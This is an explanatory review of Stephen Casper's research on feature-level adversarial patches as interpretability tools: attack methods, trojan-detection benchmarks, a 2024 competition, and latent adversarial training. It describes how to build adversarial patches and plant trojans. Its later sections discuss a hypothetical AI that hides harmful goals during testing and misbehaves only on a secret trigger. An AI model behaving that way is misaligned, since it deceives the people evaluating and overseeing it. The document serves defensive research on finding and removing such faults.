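# Feature-level adversarial examples as interpretability tools: the work of Stephen Casper and coauthors

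## What feature-level adversarial examples are and how they are made

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered or built so that a model gets it wrong while a person would not. A feature-level adversarial example is an image that leads a neural network to a wrong answer through something a person can see and name, such as a cluster of coloured circles. The best-known adversarial examples involve image classifiers, which are networks that take a picture, divide 100% confidence among a fixed list of labels, and answer with the label that has the largest share.

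In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that tiny changes to an image's pixels could make a classifier give it a different label. These pixel-level attacks are reliable, but it is hard to learn from them why they work. If you exaggerate the change until it becomes visible, it looks like noise, perhaps with a faint texture. You learn that the classifier is fallible, but not which shapes, colours or objects the network has tied to which label, or what kind of photograph it will misclassify next.

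In *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools* (2021), Stephen Casper, Max Nadeau, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gabriel Kreiman set out to build attacks that would tell a person more. Casper is a computer scientist who took his doctorate at MIT and is now an assistant professor at the Harvard Kennedy School. The four presented the paper at the NeurIPS machine learning conference in 2022. They require that a person be able to describe an attack and that the attack be robust, meaning that it keeps working across many images and viewing conditions. Without robustness a description is of little use, because if coloured circles fooled the network only in one photograph under one light, "coloured circles fool the network" would be true only of that photograph.

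Their inspiration is the ringlet butterfly, whose wings have "eyespots" that startle predators. The same spots work on different predators against different backgrounds, and anyone can say what they look like. But it is not settled that they work by resembling eyes. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of eyespot anti-predator mechanisms* (Mizuno, Lagisz and colleagues, 2024) pooled 270 measurements from 33 papers on how birds respond to eyespots and other conspicuous patterns. Eyespots raised avoidance by about 24% and the other patterns by about 17%, a difference that was not statistically significant. On balance, Mizuno and colleagues favour the view that birds avoid any conspicuous pattern, though some individual experiments do point to eye mimicry. Someone who thinks the spots work because they look like eyes may therefore be wrong about the cause. People can make the same mistake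 about an image that fools a classifier, so a description of an attack is only a hypothesis until someone tests it.

### Its place among interpretability tools

Interpretability researchers try to find out what a trained network has learned and why it behaves as it does. Saliency methods, one of the field's most popular branches, mark the parts of an existing input that mattered most to the output. Feature synthesis methods, which include feature-level adversaries, create new inputs to show what would trigger a behaviour, even when no available dataset contains the trigger.

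In 2023, Casper, Li and colleagues argued for synthesis in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*. A tool that depends on a dataset can only expose faults that the dataset already displays, and someone who has the data may do just as well by looking at how the network handles it. The argument is strongest for trojans, which are faults that somebody plants in a model on purpose so that a chosen trigger in the input, such as a smiley-face emoji, causes a chosen wrong output. A dataset-based tool would miss such a fault because an ordinary test set won't contain the trigger.

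Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a model's behaviour through the computations inside it. Making a feature-level adversary also requires access to the network's internals, but only to calculate how to improve the attack. The person then interprets the resulting picture rather than the computations.

### From pixel patches to image generators

The method builds on the adversarial patch, a small image that an attacker pastes into other images to make a classifier give a wrong answer. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, photographed a table with a banana and a notebook on it, and a classifier answered "banana" with 97% confidence. They put a printed sticker on the table, and the answer became "toaster" with 99% confidence. "Toaster" here is the target class, the wrong label that the attacker wants. They found the sticker's design by solving

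$$\hat p = \arg\max_{p}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,t,l}\big[\log \Pr(\hat y \mid A(p,x,l,t))\big]$$

where $p$ is the patch and $\hat y$ the target class. The function $A$ applies a transformation $t$ to the patch, such as a rotation or a change of scale, and pastes it into image $x$ at location $l$. $\Pr$ is the classifier's confidence in the target class, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over random choices of image, transformation and location. Because the patch has to succeed on average, it cannot lean on any particular background or position.

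The patch $p$ is hard to interpret because it is a grid of pixels, each free to take almost any value, so the search tends to produce dense, high-frequency patterns with no recognisable object in them. Brown and colleagues tried disguising the patch, for instance by keeping it close to a chosen starting image or a tie-dye pattern. This makes the patch less suspicious to a passer-by, but we learn little about the classifier from it because the experimenters chose the disguise themselves.

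An attacker can search over the inputs to an image generator instead of changing pixels directly. The generator is a network that turns a list of numbers into a realistic image, so the candidates tend to look like pictures of something recognizable. The generators in this line of work came from generative adversarial networks, or GANs, in which two networks are trained together. The discriminator learns to tell generated images from real ones, while the generator learns to produce images that the discriminator classifies as real.

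Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, used this idea to loosen the definition of an attack. Earlier work had required an adversarial image to lie within a small distance of a real one. They counted any image in the set

$$\{x \in \mathcal{O} \mid o(x) \neq f(x)\}$$

where $\mathcal{O}$ is the set of images that look realistic to people, $o(x)$ is the label a person would give and $f(x)$ is the classifier's. The change was not cosmetic. One defence came with a mathematical guarantee that small pixel changes (up to 0.1 on a scale of 0 to 1) could flip at most 5.8% of its answers on handwritten digits. Of the images that Song and colleagues generated to fool that classifier, human labellers agreed that 88.8% showed the intended digit. Casper and colleagues adopt this "unrestricted" standard: an attack succeeds when the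 network's label differs from a person's.

The closest precursor is *Naturalistic Physical Adversarial Patch for Object Detectors* by Hu, Kung and colleagues (2021). They searched over the input numbers of BigGAN, an image generator trained on the ImageNet photograph collection, for patches that would hide a person from a detection system when printed on a T-shirt. They set the generator to produce images of a dog and kept its input numbers within a fixed range, because numbers far from those used in training give unrealistic pictures.

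### The attack step by step

Casper and colleagues also use BigGAN, but they intervene mainly in the middle of the network. By default they attack ResNet50, a widely used classifier that sorts images into ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The attack leaves both networks fixed and changes only a perturbation, $\delta$, to the generator's latent, meaning its activations between input and output. A patch attack repeats these steps.

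1. BigGAN begins to compute an image. Part of the way through, the procedure adds $\delta$ to the latent, and the remaining layers turn the altered latent into a picture.
2. The procedure inserts this picture into a source image, at a random position and under random transformations.
3. ResNet50 classifies the combined image, and a loss function measures how far its answer is from the target class.
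4. Every step is differentiable, so calculus gives the direction in which each number in $\delta$ should move to reduce the loss. The procedure adjusts $\delta$ slightly and starts again with fresh images, positions and transformations.

The last step requires white-box access. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines a white-box attacker as one with full knowledge of the system and a black-box attacker as one with little or none. A developer debugging their own model is likely to have white-box access, but a criminal is much less likely to.

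In symbols, the procedure looks for

$$\arg\min_{\delta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,t,l}\big[ L_{\text{x-ent}}(C(a),\, y_{\text{targ}}) + L_{\text{reg}}(a)\big], \qquad a = A(x,\delta,t,l)$$

Here $C$ is the classifier under attack, $y_{\text{targ}}$ is the target class, and $A$ is the process that produces the adversarial image $a$ from the perturbation, a transformation $t$, a location $l$ and a source image $x$ drawn from a distribution $\mathcal{X}$. The first loss, $L_{\text{x-ent}}$, is the targeted cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the classifier's confidence in the target class. It falls as that confidence rises, from about 4.6 at 1% confidence to about 0.1 at 90%. This loss is the 2017 patch objective with the sign reversed and $\delta$ in place of the pixels. The second loss, $L_{\text{reg}}$, is a regularizer, a penalty on how the result looks.

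The source distribution $\mathcal{X}$ determines what kind of feature the attack searches for. If $\mathcal{X}$ contains many kinds of images, the attack searches for a feature that produces the target label in almost any image. If $\mathcal{X}$ contains only bees and the target is "fly", it searches for a feature that makes this particular classifier label a bee as a fly. That feature may have no effect on a picture of a bus.

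The transformations simulate real-world conditions. For patches, Casper and colleagues vary the colours, blur the image, add noise, rotate it and change the perspective. For the other variants, they use only blurring and horizontal flips.

### Three ways to insert a feature

The procedure above is the patch attack, in which the generator makes a square picture covering at most 1/16 of the image (a quarter of its width by a quarter of its height).

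A region attack alters an image while BigGAN is generating it, instead of pasting a patch onto an existing image. A layer of the generator holds its activations as a stack of grids, one per channel. The attack picks a random square position, which stays fixed throughout training, and replaces the activations there in every channel with learned values. The replacement may take up 1/8 of the latent. The later layers process the altered part together with its surroundings, so the new feature can blend into the scene in a way that a pasted square cannot.

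The generalized patch combines the two. Casper and colleagues first make a region attack, then compare the image before and after, smooth the differences and keep the tenth of the pixels that changed most. This leaves a cut-out of any shape, again limited to 1/8 of the image, that they can place anywhere on other images. For both region and generalized patch attacks, they also penalize visible differences between the altered image and the original. An appendix describes a fourth variant, the channel attack, which changes a quarter of the channels across the entire image.

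### A disguise meant to teach

A generator left to itself could meet the objective in a dull way. Asked for a patch that makes ResNet50 answer "fly", it could draw a fly. The rest of the regularizer exists to prevent this:

$$L_{\text{reg}}(a) = \lambda_1 TV(a) + \lambda_2 L_{\text{logistic}}(D(q)) + \lambda_3 H(C'(q)) - \lambda_4 L_{\text{x-ent}}(C'(q),\, y_{\text{targ}})$$

Here $a$ is the adversarial image, $q$ is the patch cut from it and resized, and each $\lambda$ is a weight the researchers choose.

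$TV$ is total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. Penalising it smooths the image and discourages the fine-grained patterns that people find unreadable. All the attacks use this term. The other three terms, which make up the disguise, are optional.

$D$ is BigGAN's discriminator, and $L_{\text{logistic}}$ is large when the discriminator classifies the patch as fake, so this term favours realism. $H$ is entropy, which measures how widely a second classifier, $C'$, spreads its probability across labels. It is zero when $C'$ assigns all its probability to one label and about 6.9 when $C'$ divides it evenly among 1,000. Keeping entropy low pushes the patch to look like one particular class. The final term is a cross-entropy with a minus sign, so minimising the loss pushes the cross-entropy up and makes the patch look unlike the target class.

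For $C'$, Casper and colleagues use adversarially trained versions of ResNet50, meaning versions trained on adversarial examples. They found that using these networks made the patches easier to interpret.

The patch must make ResNet50 output "fly" when inserted into another picture, but $C'$ must not classify the patch alone as a fly. A patch that meets both demands shows a feature that the network associates with flies but that isn't a fly, which is what a person debugging the network would want to know about. Casper and colleagues say the main goal of the disguise is to help people learn, not to fool them. Hu and colleagues, by contrast, wanted a natural look to avoid arousing suspicion, and a dog served as well as anything else. Casper and colleagues let the training process choose the disguise, so the disguise itself provides information about the network.

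The disguise does not always hold. One patch with the target class "pufferfish" clearly depicts a crane, but its colouring and patterning also resemble a pufferfish's. Casper and colleagues suspect that the crane's finer details fade when the patch is shrunk to fit into a picture, leaving the pufferfish-like parts more prominent. They accept that the more a patch resembles its target, the less it is disguised. They add that a resemblance is much easier to spot once you have been told what to look for. That is fair, but it means that the strength of a disguise depends partly on who is looking. Because the competing demands make success vary, Casper and colleagues tell users of their code to run several trials every time.

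Most of the techniques came from earlier work. The averaging over images and positions comes from Brown and colleagues, who already worked with ImageNet classifiers. Several groups had also searched inside generators, but for attacks on simpler tasks, such as recognising digits or detecting people. The 2022 paper applied generator-based attacks to ImageNet classification, added a disguise selected during training, and used the attacks to study what a network has learned.

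It also inherited a dependence on the generator, which can only produce the kinds of images it has learned to produce. Better generators improve picture quality, and Lin, Chu and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion to Confusion*, have since made patches with diffusion models, a newer type. Better generators help less with a problem that Casper raised in an interview with Filan (2023) on the AXRP podcast. A pretrained generator gives more readable features because it restricts the search to familiar-looking ones, but this also makes it worse at finding strange inputs. Casper said it might not be much better for this purpose than the dataset it was trained on, which would remove much of the reason to synthesise features.

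## Do these images help people find a network's faults?

A person who describes a patch may still be wrong about why it works. In three papers and a public competition, Casper and his coauthors tested how well the patches help people find a network's faults. They began with hand-picked examples and moved towards faults whose causes they knew in advance.

### How strong the patches are

In the 2022 paper, Casper and colleagues compared seven ways of making a patch: their full method, five versions of it with parts removed, and the pixel-level method of Brown and colleagues. For each, they drew target classes at random until they had 250 "disguised" patches, which ResNet50 did not label as the target class when it processed them alone. They then pasted every patch into 100 images and averaged the network's confidence in the target class. This average was lowest for the pixel-level patches.

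They also pasted in photographs of the target class, shrunk to the size of a patch. These produced a mean confidence of only 0.0024, so a synthetic patch is much better at producing the target label than a small photograph. This makes the patches harder to interpret, because a patch may isolate a feature that the network weighs very heavily, or it may contain something effective that no person would notice.

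The patches also worked when printed. Casper and colleagues made 100 more, printed the ten with the highest confidence, and photographed each beside nine everyday objects, such as a banana and a backpack. Over these 90 photographs, the mean confidence in the target class was 0.312, more than half of what they achieved digitally. The standard deviation was 0.318, so some combinations worked well and others hardly at all. A typical patch would probably do worse, since these were the best ten of 100.

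In one smaller experiment, patches trained against a group of other classifiers sometimes fooled ResNet50, though many failed. A second experiment tested training on attacked images as a defence. Across five pairs of similar classes, such as alligator and crocodile, this raised the network's accuracy at telling the pair apart by an average of 42 percentage points.

### From coloured circles to a traffic light

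Unlike those experiments, Casper and colleagues' copy/paste attacks required a person to interpret the patches. In a copy/paste attack, someone pastes one natural image into another and the network misclassifies the result. The researchers first trained patches to make ResNet50 label bees as flies, and the patches showed coloured circles. A person then had to think of a real object with coloured circles, and guessed a traffic light. When the researchers pasted a picture of a traffic light into a picture of a bee, the network went from 55% confidence in "bee" to 97% confidence in "fly".

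This is much better evidence than a plausible caption, because the guess passed a test it could have failed. The traffic light was a natural image, so it could not contain any invisible pattern that the optimisation might have hidden in the synthetic patch.

Still, these examples show the method at its best. For each pair of classes, the researchers could try up to ten natural objects, and they displayed the six source images, out of 50, on which the pasted object most raised the network's confidence in the target. The examples show that such failures exist, but not how common they are. Bees and flies are also similar, and a small change can sway a network that is only 55% confident in "bee". The researchers didn't use the disguise terms to make the patches that guided these guesses, so the experiment doesn't test whether the disguise helps people learn.

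Casper and colleagues also asked whether an existing tool, feature visualization, would have revealed the same objects. It adjusts an image until it activates a chosen part of the network as strongly as possible. They used it to make six images for each class and found little sign of traffic lights in the "fly" images. In another attack, a blue object made the network label an Indian elephant as an African one, but the visualizations of African elephants were no bluer than those of Indian elephants. Their explanation is that feature visualization shows what is typical of a fly, whereas their attack looks for what would make the network label a bee as a fly.

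That argument makes sense, but Casper and coauthors judged the images themselves, already knew which objects to look for, and used only four pairs of classes. They also accept that feature visualization would be enough for the simpler task of finding what a network associates with a class in general, such as a link between the label "bikini" and a particular type of skin.

### Automating the guess

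Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell (2022) then automated the step in which a person thinks of an object to paste, such as the traffic light. *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks* describes their search procedure, SNAFUE (Search for Natural Adversarial Features Using Embeddings).

SNAFUE starts from ten synthetic feature-level patches for a given source and target class, plus a bank of 265,457 natural images. The classifier processes each of them separately, and the procedure records the activations in its second-to-last layer. This list of numbers is the image's embedding. The procedure then measures how similar each natural image is to each synthetic patch:

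$$S_{ij} = \frac{u_i \cdot v_j}{\lVert u_i\rVert\,\lVert v_j\rVert}$$

where $u_i$ is the embedding of natural image $i$ and $v_j$ is the embedding of synthetic patch $j$. The score is 1 when the two embeddings point in the same direction. Before the comparison, SNAFUE reduces the weight of activations that vary a lot among the ten patches and raises the weight of the patches that fool the network best.

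It keeps the 300 most similar natural images, leaving out any for which the target class is among the classifier's ten most likely labels, because pasting in a fly to get the answer "fly" would reveal little. It then pastes each of the 300 into 50 source images and keeps the ten that raise confidence in the target most. Testing the whole bank this way would take more than 13 million classifications per attack, compared with 15,000 for the shortlist.

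Casper and colleagues first tried to reproduce nine copy/paste attacks people had found by hand, three of them from the 2022 paper. SNAFUE found natural images that worked in all nine cases, and in most cases the images resembled the objects people had chosen. It also found features the earlier researchers had not identified.

Casper and coauthors then searched much more widely. For each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, they attacked towards the five classes that the network most often confused with it, which gave 5,000 attacks and 50,000 natural patches. Many of the results are easy to describe. Patches showing cats made the network label envelopes as cartons, and ones showing young children made it label tandem bicycles as tricycles, presumably because of what tends to appear together in the training photographs. Other errors look more like quirks of what the network learned, such as treating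 black and white birds as evidence of a killer whale.

Of the 50,000 SNAFUE patches, 3,451 (6.9%) succeeded at least half the time. As a control, Casper and colleagues cut patches from the centres of photographs of the target class and screened them in the same way, and 10.4% of those met the same threshold. The higher rate is unsurprising, because a control patch usually shows the target object itself, so the combined picture does contain a carton or a tricycle. The control indicates how strongly real evidence for the target affects the network, and SNAFUE achieved about two-thirds of that success rate using images that the network did not itself link to the target.

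The control does not isolate the contribution of the embeddings. Measuring that would require screening 300 randomly chosen natural images and counting how many worked. Quite a few might work when the network already confuses the two classes.

This worry is greater when the classes are unrelated. With pedestrian safety in mind, Casper and colleagues ran 100 attacks meant to make a network classify images of clothing as traffic-related objects. Only one of 1,000 natural patches worked on at least half of the source images, while the synthetic patches for the same attacks usually did. Casper and colleagues suggest that this may reflect a limitation of SNAFUE or of copy/paste attacks generally. Another possibility is that, between unrelated classes, synthetic patches rely on something that no natural object in the bank has. If so, a person who described such a patch in terms of familiar objects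 would be wrong about why it works.

### Planted faults with known answers

Copy/paste attacks confirm a guess when it works, but they can't reveal which faults a tool has missed. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper and colleagues got round this by planting the faults themselves. They retrained a ResNet50 on altered data until it had 12 trojans of three types:

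- Four patch trojans respond to a small pasted image. A smiley emoji, for example, makes the network answer "bullfrog".
- Four style trojans respond to the texture of the whole picture, such as jellybeans or elephant skin.
- Four natural-feature trojans respond to an object that was already in the photograph. A fork makes the network answer "cicada".

The patch and style trojans worked on 82% to 100% of test images, and the natural-feature ones on only 31% to 43%.

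The researchers then tried to reconstruct the triggers with nine feature synthesis methods, using the ten best images from each method for every trojan. They recruited 1,000 people and split them into ten groups of 100. Nine of the groups each saw images from a single method, and the tenth saw images from all nine. For each trojan, participants chose which of eight objects the images reminded them of, so random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

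The table shows the average share of correct answers for the main methods. The generator variant retrains the image generator to produce many patches, while the 2022 method makes one at a time. TABOR is an earlier method for reconstructing trojan triggers.

| Method | Patch trojans | Style trojans | Natural-feature trojans | All 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All nine methods together | 58% | 8% | 81% | 49% |
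| Feature-level adversaries (2022 method) | 51% | 12% | 80% | 47% |
| Generator variant | 42% | 13% | 71% | 42% |
| SNAFUE | 29% | 10% | 77% | 39% |
| Feature visualization of the target label (best version) | 62% | 6% | 45% | 37% |
| Pixel-level adversarial patches | 48% | 18% | 25% | 30% |
| TABOR | 20% | 27% | 9% | 18% |

Feature-level adversaries had the highest overall score of any single method. Their lead comes from the natural-feature trojans, where they scored 80%, against 25% for pixel-level patches. Feature visualization did better on pasted patches. This pattern fits the method, since a generator trained on photographs is well suited to drawing forks and sandwiches. Casper and colleagues consider natural-feature trojans the most realistic of the three types, because networks also pick up such associations from ordinary data. These trojans were also the most weakly planted, so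 the strength of the association can't explain why people found them so often.

No method reliably exposed the style trojans. TABOR had the best average, at 27%, and the three methods from Casper's group scored at or slightly below chance.

The overall ranking rests on only 12 trojans, so the result for a single trojan could change it. With the 2022 method, 98% of participants identified the fork, but only 1% did with the generator variant. If the variant had matched the 2022 method on that trojan, it would have averaged almost 50% and come first. Casper told Filan that the variant's image looked something like a pile of spaghetti in front of grey stripes, and that people answered "bowl". Casper thought that someone used to these images would have recognised the stripes as a fork's tines.

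Casper and colleagues also tested 16 saliency methods on images that contained a patch trigger, and measured how well the area each method marked matched the trigger's location. Most struggled to beat a simple edge detector. Only occlusion, which covers parts of an image and records how the output changes, beat it consistently. Casper and colleagues conclude that synthesis tools "do more with less", since these tools never receive the trigger. The conclusion is reasonable, but the two kinds of tool were tested and scored differently, so the results don't show how large the advantage is.

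### Objections to the benchmark

The three best single methods all came from the group that designed the test. The participants had no stake in the outcome, which protects against the most obvious bias, but the group also chose the triggers, tuned some of the competing methods and decided how to present the results.

Casper and colleagues repeated the test using CLIP, a model that matches images with text, instead of people. No method scored above 21%, and the methods ranked differently than they had with people. The researchers concluded that human trials were still the better standard. That is probably right when the purpose is to help humans, but human trials make every new comparison slow and expensive.

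Filan raised a more basic doubt about whether synthesis methods should be expected to find trojans at all. Suppose a network is trained to label thousands of pictures of dogs, and a few of Filan's grinning face, as "dog". A tool asked to generate an image that the network labels "dog" would most likely produce a dog. Casper granted that such a search is not exhaustive and could miss the most insidious failures. The disguise term in the 2022 method partly addresses this problem by steering the search away from dogs, but it cannot ensure that the search finds the face.

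Filan also asked why the triggers had to be visible to people, when easier kinds of trojan might have made a more informative test. Casper said this was mostly for convenience, because human judges can't recognise a trigger they can't see, and agreed that it made the test somewhat less realistic. He said the researchers chose trojans over tasks such as predicting how well a network will do on new data because they know exactly what the right answer is, and because finding a trojan resembles ordinary debugging.

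The survey didn't explain how the methods worked, and Filan suspected that people who understood the tools would do better. Casper agreed that this was an important gap and described the results as "a probable floor". When he informally quizzed colleagues, they tended to get about two out of four right, but the sample was too small to support a conclusion.

More skilled people might do better, but the task was also easier than looking for an unknown bug. Participants had eight options and knew that one was correct, while an engineer has no such list. Planted trojans also tend to be unusually strong associations, so Casper and colleagues accept that real faults may be much harder to find.

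There is some evidence that planted and natural faults are related. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) summarises a multi-year programme on trojans run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. The programme found that networks often develop "natural trojans" by learning shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass, and that attackers can potentially exploit these much as they would planted ones. Some of the methods developed for planted trojans also helped to find natural ones. These findings make the benchmark more relevant to ordinary debugging, but they don't show how well a score on planted triggers such as forks and emojis would predict success at finding natural faults.

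### The 2024 competition and diffusion models

Casper's group next opened the benchmark to outsiders through a competition at the 2024 SaTML conference on machine learning security. Entrants had to beat the 49% record on the same 12 trojans, and 100 paid participants again served as judges. According to MIT CSAIL, which hosted the competition, a team led by Yun won and set a new record with a fine-tuned generator of feature-level adversaries. So the approach also worked best when outsiders were trying to beat its inventors' score.

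A second challenge was closer to real debugging. The organisers had hidden four more natural-feature trojans in the network, and entrants could look for them by any means, with one guess for each. Entrants had no multiple-choice options, and the people interpreting the images were specialists. Yun's team found all four triggers, which were a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. These trojans were also weak, with the chair working on only 17.6% of test images.

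This is the best evidence that feature-level adversaries can lead a skilled person to an unknown fault. But Nicolson also found all four faults with TextCAVs, which starts from words rather than synthesised pictures, and an entrant using SNAFUE found one. The entrants knew that there were four faults and that each trigger was a natural object, which narrowed the search considerably.

Two other entries found three of the four. One was Feature Embeddings Using Diffusion (FEUD), which also came second in the main competition. Diffusion models make images by removing noise step by step, and in 2023 Casper told Filan that they were already the state of the art for producing adversarial features. As Reese and colleagues describe it, FEUD first builds a rough trigger by a method similar to the 2017 adversarial patch, with a penalty for resembling the target class. CLIP then generates a text description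 of the result. Finally, a diffusion model uses both to make a clearer picture.

FEUD's last step uses a diffusion model to make the trigger easier to read. This happens after the search has ended, so the classifier's response doesn't guide the changes, whereas in the 2022 method it shapes the final picture. The diffusion model could add a convincing detail that has no effect on the network, or turn an ambiguous shape into the wrong object, so a careful user would test the finished picture on the classifier again.

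FEUD lost to a feature-level generator in both challenges, so the competition gives no reason to think that diffusion has superseded the older approach. It doesn't rule that out either, because none of the four ranked entries replaced BigGAN with a diffusion model inside the search, as Lin and colleagues did to make their patches.

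## Casper's case for studying interpretability and robustness together

Casper thinks all interpretability research should be tested much as he tested his own patches, by checking whether a tool helps someone find or fix a fault at least as well as simpler methods would. He argued this in a series of LessWrong forum posts that begins with *The Engineer’s Interpretability Sequence (EIS) I* (2023), posted under the name scasper. One dataset already listed 5,199 interpretability papers, but Casper saw few tools that an engineer would use.

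### An engineer's standard

In *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*, Casper says a test of this kind can take three forms. Researchers can use a tool to predict how a model will handle unusual inputs, to change the model's behaviour by editing it, or to replace the model with a simpler program that does the same job. In each case, someone can check the result and also try the job without the tool.

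Casper told Filan that the field needs a mixture of basic research and engineering work, but that researchers concerned with AI safety had leaned too far towards basic research, where progress is hard to judge. He listed 21 or 22 papers with clear engineering value, most of them from outside the AI safety community, though he called the list subjective and incomplete.

Demanding useful tools could end research that needs more time. In the comments under Casper's first post, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, wrote that a lack of tools would not be alarming if researchers had a clear plan and were still building its parts. But he suspected that many of them were working from a rough sense that interpretability must help somehow. Casper asked for examples of a clear plan. Neel Nanda, who now runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, offered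 Anthropic's work on superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. Researchers may well have to solve that problem before they can trace computations in large language models. This is a good reason to give the research more time, though it is unclear how much.

### Robust networks are often easier to read

Casper told Filan that the studies of interpretability and adversarial attacks are "inextricably connected", partly because making a network harder to fool tends to make it easier to interpret, and vice versa.

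The most striking evidence comes from adversarial training. Feature visualization on an ordinary network tends to produce noise unless the researcher adds penalties that favour natural-looking pictures. In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (2019), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues got recognisable features from adversarially trained networks without these penalties. Making a network more interpretable also seems to make it more robust. In *Toward Transparent AI* (2022), Casper, Räuker, Ho and Hadfield-Menell survey more than 300 works, including several on methods that train a network to have clearer saliency maps and make it more robust as a result.

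The correlation between interpretability and robustness looks real, but getting a clearer picture of a network is different from finding a fault in it. Casper notes that Engstrom and colleagues did not attempt an engineering task. Possibly neither property causes the other, since both might come from any training penalty that pushes a network towards simpler solutions.

An adversarially trained ImageNet classifier is usually less accurate on ordinary photographs, so a developer may have to give up some performance to get a network that people can interpret. The 2022 patch attack avoided this tradeoff because it used robust networks only to guide how the patch was disguised.

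### Attacks as tests of understanding

If you understand how a network works, you should be able to work out what will fool it. The traffic light that made a network mistake a bee for a fly is one example. Filan gave another from Go, where researchers at FAR trained a program to beat the best Go models. The program is otherwise so weak that a person could beat it after a day or two of lessons. But a decent player can study how it plays against the strong model and copy its strategy, which suggests that the player has learned something true about the strong model.

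An attack is good evidence of understanding only if the understanding came first. An optimiser with access to a network's internals can usually find some way to fool it without anyone learning how the network works. Even a well-planned attack tests someone's understanding of only the part of the network it involves, so the attack could succeed even if they were wrong about the rest of the network.

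Casper also argues that an attack is already a kind of interpretation, because identifying a class of inputs that fools a network reveals something meaningful about the network. He granted to Filan that this information may not be rich or mechanistic. His claim is close to true by definition, so whether an attack counts as an interpretation matters less than whether it helps anyone predict what the network will do next. Trojans show how closely the two fields overlap in practice, because finding one is an interpretability problem and removing it is a robustness problem.

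### A trigger that nobody can find

Casper's remaining argument is about faults that no search over inputs would expose, including a search for feature-level adversaries. In his example, which comes from the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, an AI system with harmful goals behaves well throughout testing and misbehaves only when it sees the factors of RSA-2048.

RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number made by multiplying two large primes. A computer can check a proposed pair of factors almost instantly by multiplying them, but finding the pair is extremely hard, so the system can easily recognise a trigger that its testers cannot produce. Testers can't guess the factors, because there are more than $10^{300}$ primes of about the right size. Step-by-step optimisation, as in the patch attack, doesn't help either, because a number that is nearly a factor of RSA-2048 brings the system no closer to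 misbehaving.

Suppose a single neuron in the system outputs 1 when the factors are present and 0 otherwise, and the system misbehaves whenever that output is above 0.5. Casper says this example is much too simple, but it illustrates the idea. Testers who can't find an input that activates the neuron can set its output to 1 directly.

Latent adversarial training builds this into the training process:

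$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon} L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the earlier part of the model, $g_\theta$ is the rest, $\theta$ is the model's weights, $x$ is an input and $y$ is the output the developers want. The inner step looks for the perturbation $\delta$, no larger than $\epsilon$, that maximizes the loss $L$. The outer step then adjusts the weights so that the model behaves well despite the perturbation. This $\delta$ perturbs the model that the developers want to fix, whereas the $\delta$ in the 2022 attack perturbed an image generator. In the example, training would weaken the connection between the neuron and the bad behaviour without anyone having to factor the number or even know which neuron was responsible.

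The other approach is mechanistic interpretability, in which a researcher would trace the computation and find the neuron. Casper told Filan that he thinks only these two approaches have a chance against such failures. He points out that all 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI in Evan Hubinger's 2020 overview rely on interpretability or a relative of latent adversarial training. This shows what researchers hoped would work, but not whether it does.

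Access to a network's internals doesn't guarantee that someone can find a trojan either. Filan said he had heard from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson that someone can plant a trojan in a two-layer network so that finding it is as hard as solving a difficult graph problem, even with every weight visible. Casper had assumed that this result applied only to people who couldn't see the weights. The result describes a worst case, and ordinary training may never produce anything so well hidden, but it means that seeing the internals makes the RSA-2048 problem easier only if the mechanism isn't hidden there too.

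### Justified and unjustified triggers

Filan objected that latent adversarial training might depend on mechanistic interpretability. Almost any output a model can give is right in some situation, since the developers would otherwise have blocked it. One neuron might detect the factors of RSA-2048, while another detects a very good reason to do something that normally looks bad. A perturbation could activate either one. To train away the model's response to the first neuron and keep its response to the second, you would seem to need to know what each neuron means.

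Casper agreed that this was a good point but replied that developers can't block every kind of bad output in advance. They can remove offensive words from a language model's vocabulary, for example, but they can't prevent lying that way. He also conceded that anyone who could reliably recognise bad behaviour could filter it out instead of training against it. In practice, recognising it may take a human judge, who can't check every output, so he wanted both filters and models that are robust without them.

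This explains why latent adversarial training could be useful alongside a filter, but it doesn't really answer Filan. If the perturbation has made the model represent the situation as an emergency, punishing the emergency response teaches it the wrong response to emergencies. Developers could include real emergencies in the training data and reward the right response to them, but that would cover only the cases they had thought of.

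### What happened when researchers tried it

Latent adversarial training was a proposal when Casper began the sequence. In 2024 he and three colleagues tested it on image classification, text classification and text generation in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*. They tried to remove trojans without using the triggers, and to defend against kinds of attack absent from training. The latent version usually did better than adversarial training on inputs, both against the new attacks and on ordinary data.

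Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2024), including Casper, then used perturbations that push a language model towards a particular bad behaviour, such as complying with a harmful request, rather than ones that disrupt good behaviour in any way. Adding this step made models more resistant to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safety training, and it outperformed a strong earlier defence with far less computation. It also helped to remove trojans when the researchers didn't know the trigger.

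These results support the central idea of the RSA-2048 example, that developers can weaken a response without finding the input that sets it off. But the targeted version needs examples of the bad behaviour, so developers must already know which behaviour they are worried about. The tests also used planted trojans that nobody had designed to resist this kind of training. A model that had learned to hide a harmful goal across many neurons might be much harder to fix.

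### Why reverse-engineering is hard

Casper's doubts about mechanistic interpretability are mostly about scale. He told Filan that researchers have to form a hypothesis about the computation inside a network and then test whether the network works that way. He thinks the testing is manageable. One method, causal scrubbing, replaces a network's activations with activations from other inputs wherever the hypothesis implies that the swap shouldn't matter. If the network's answers change a lot, the hypothesis is wrong or incomplete.

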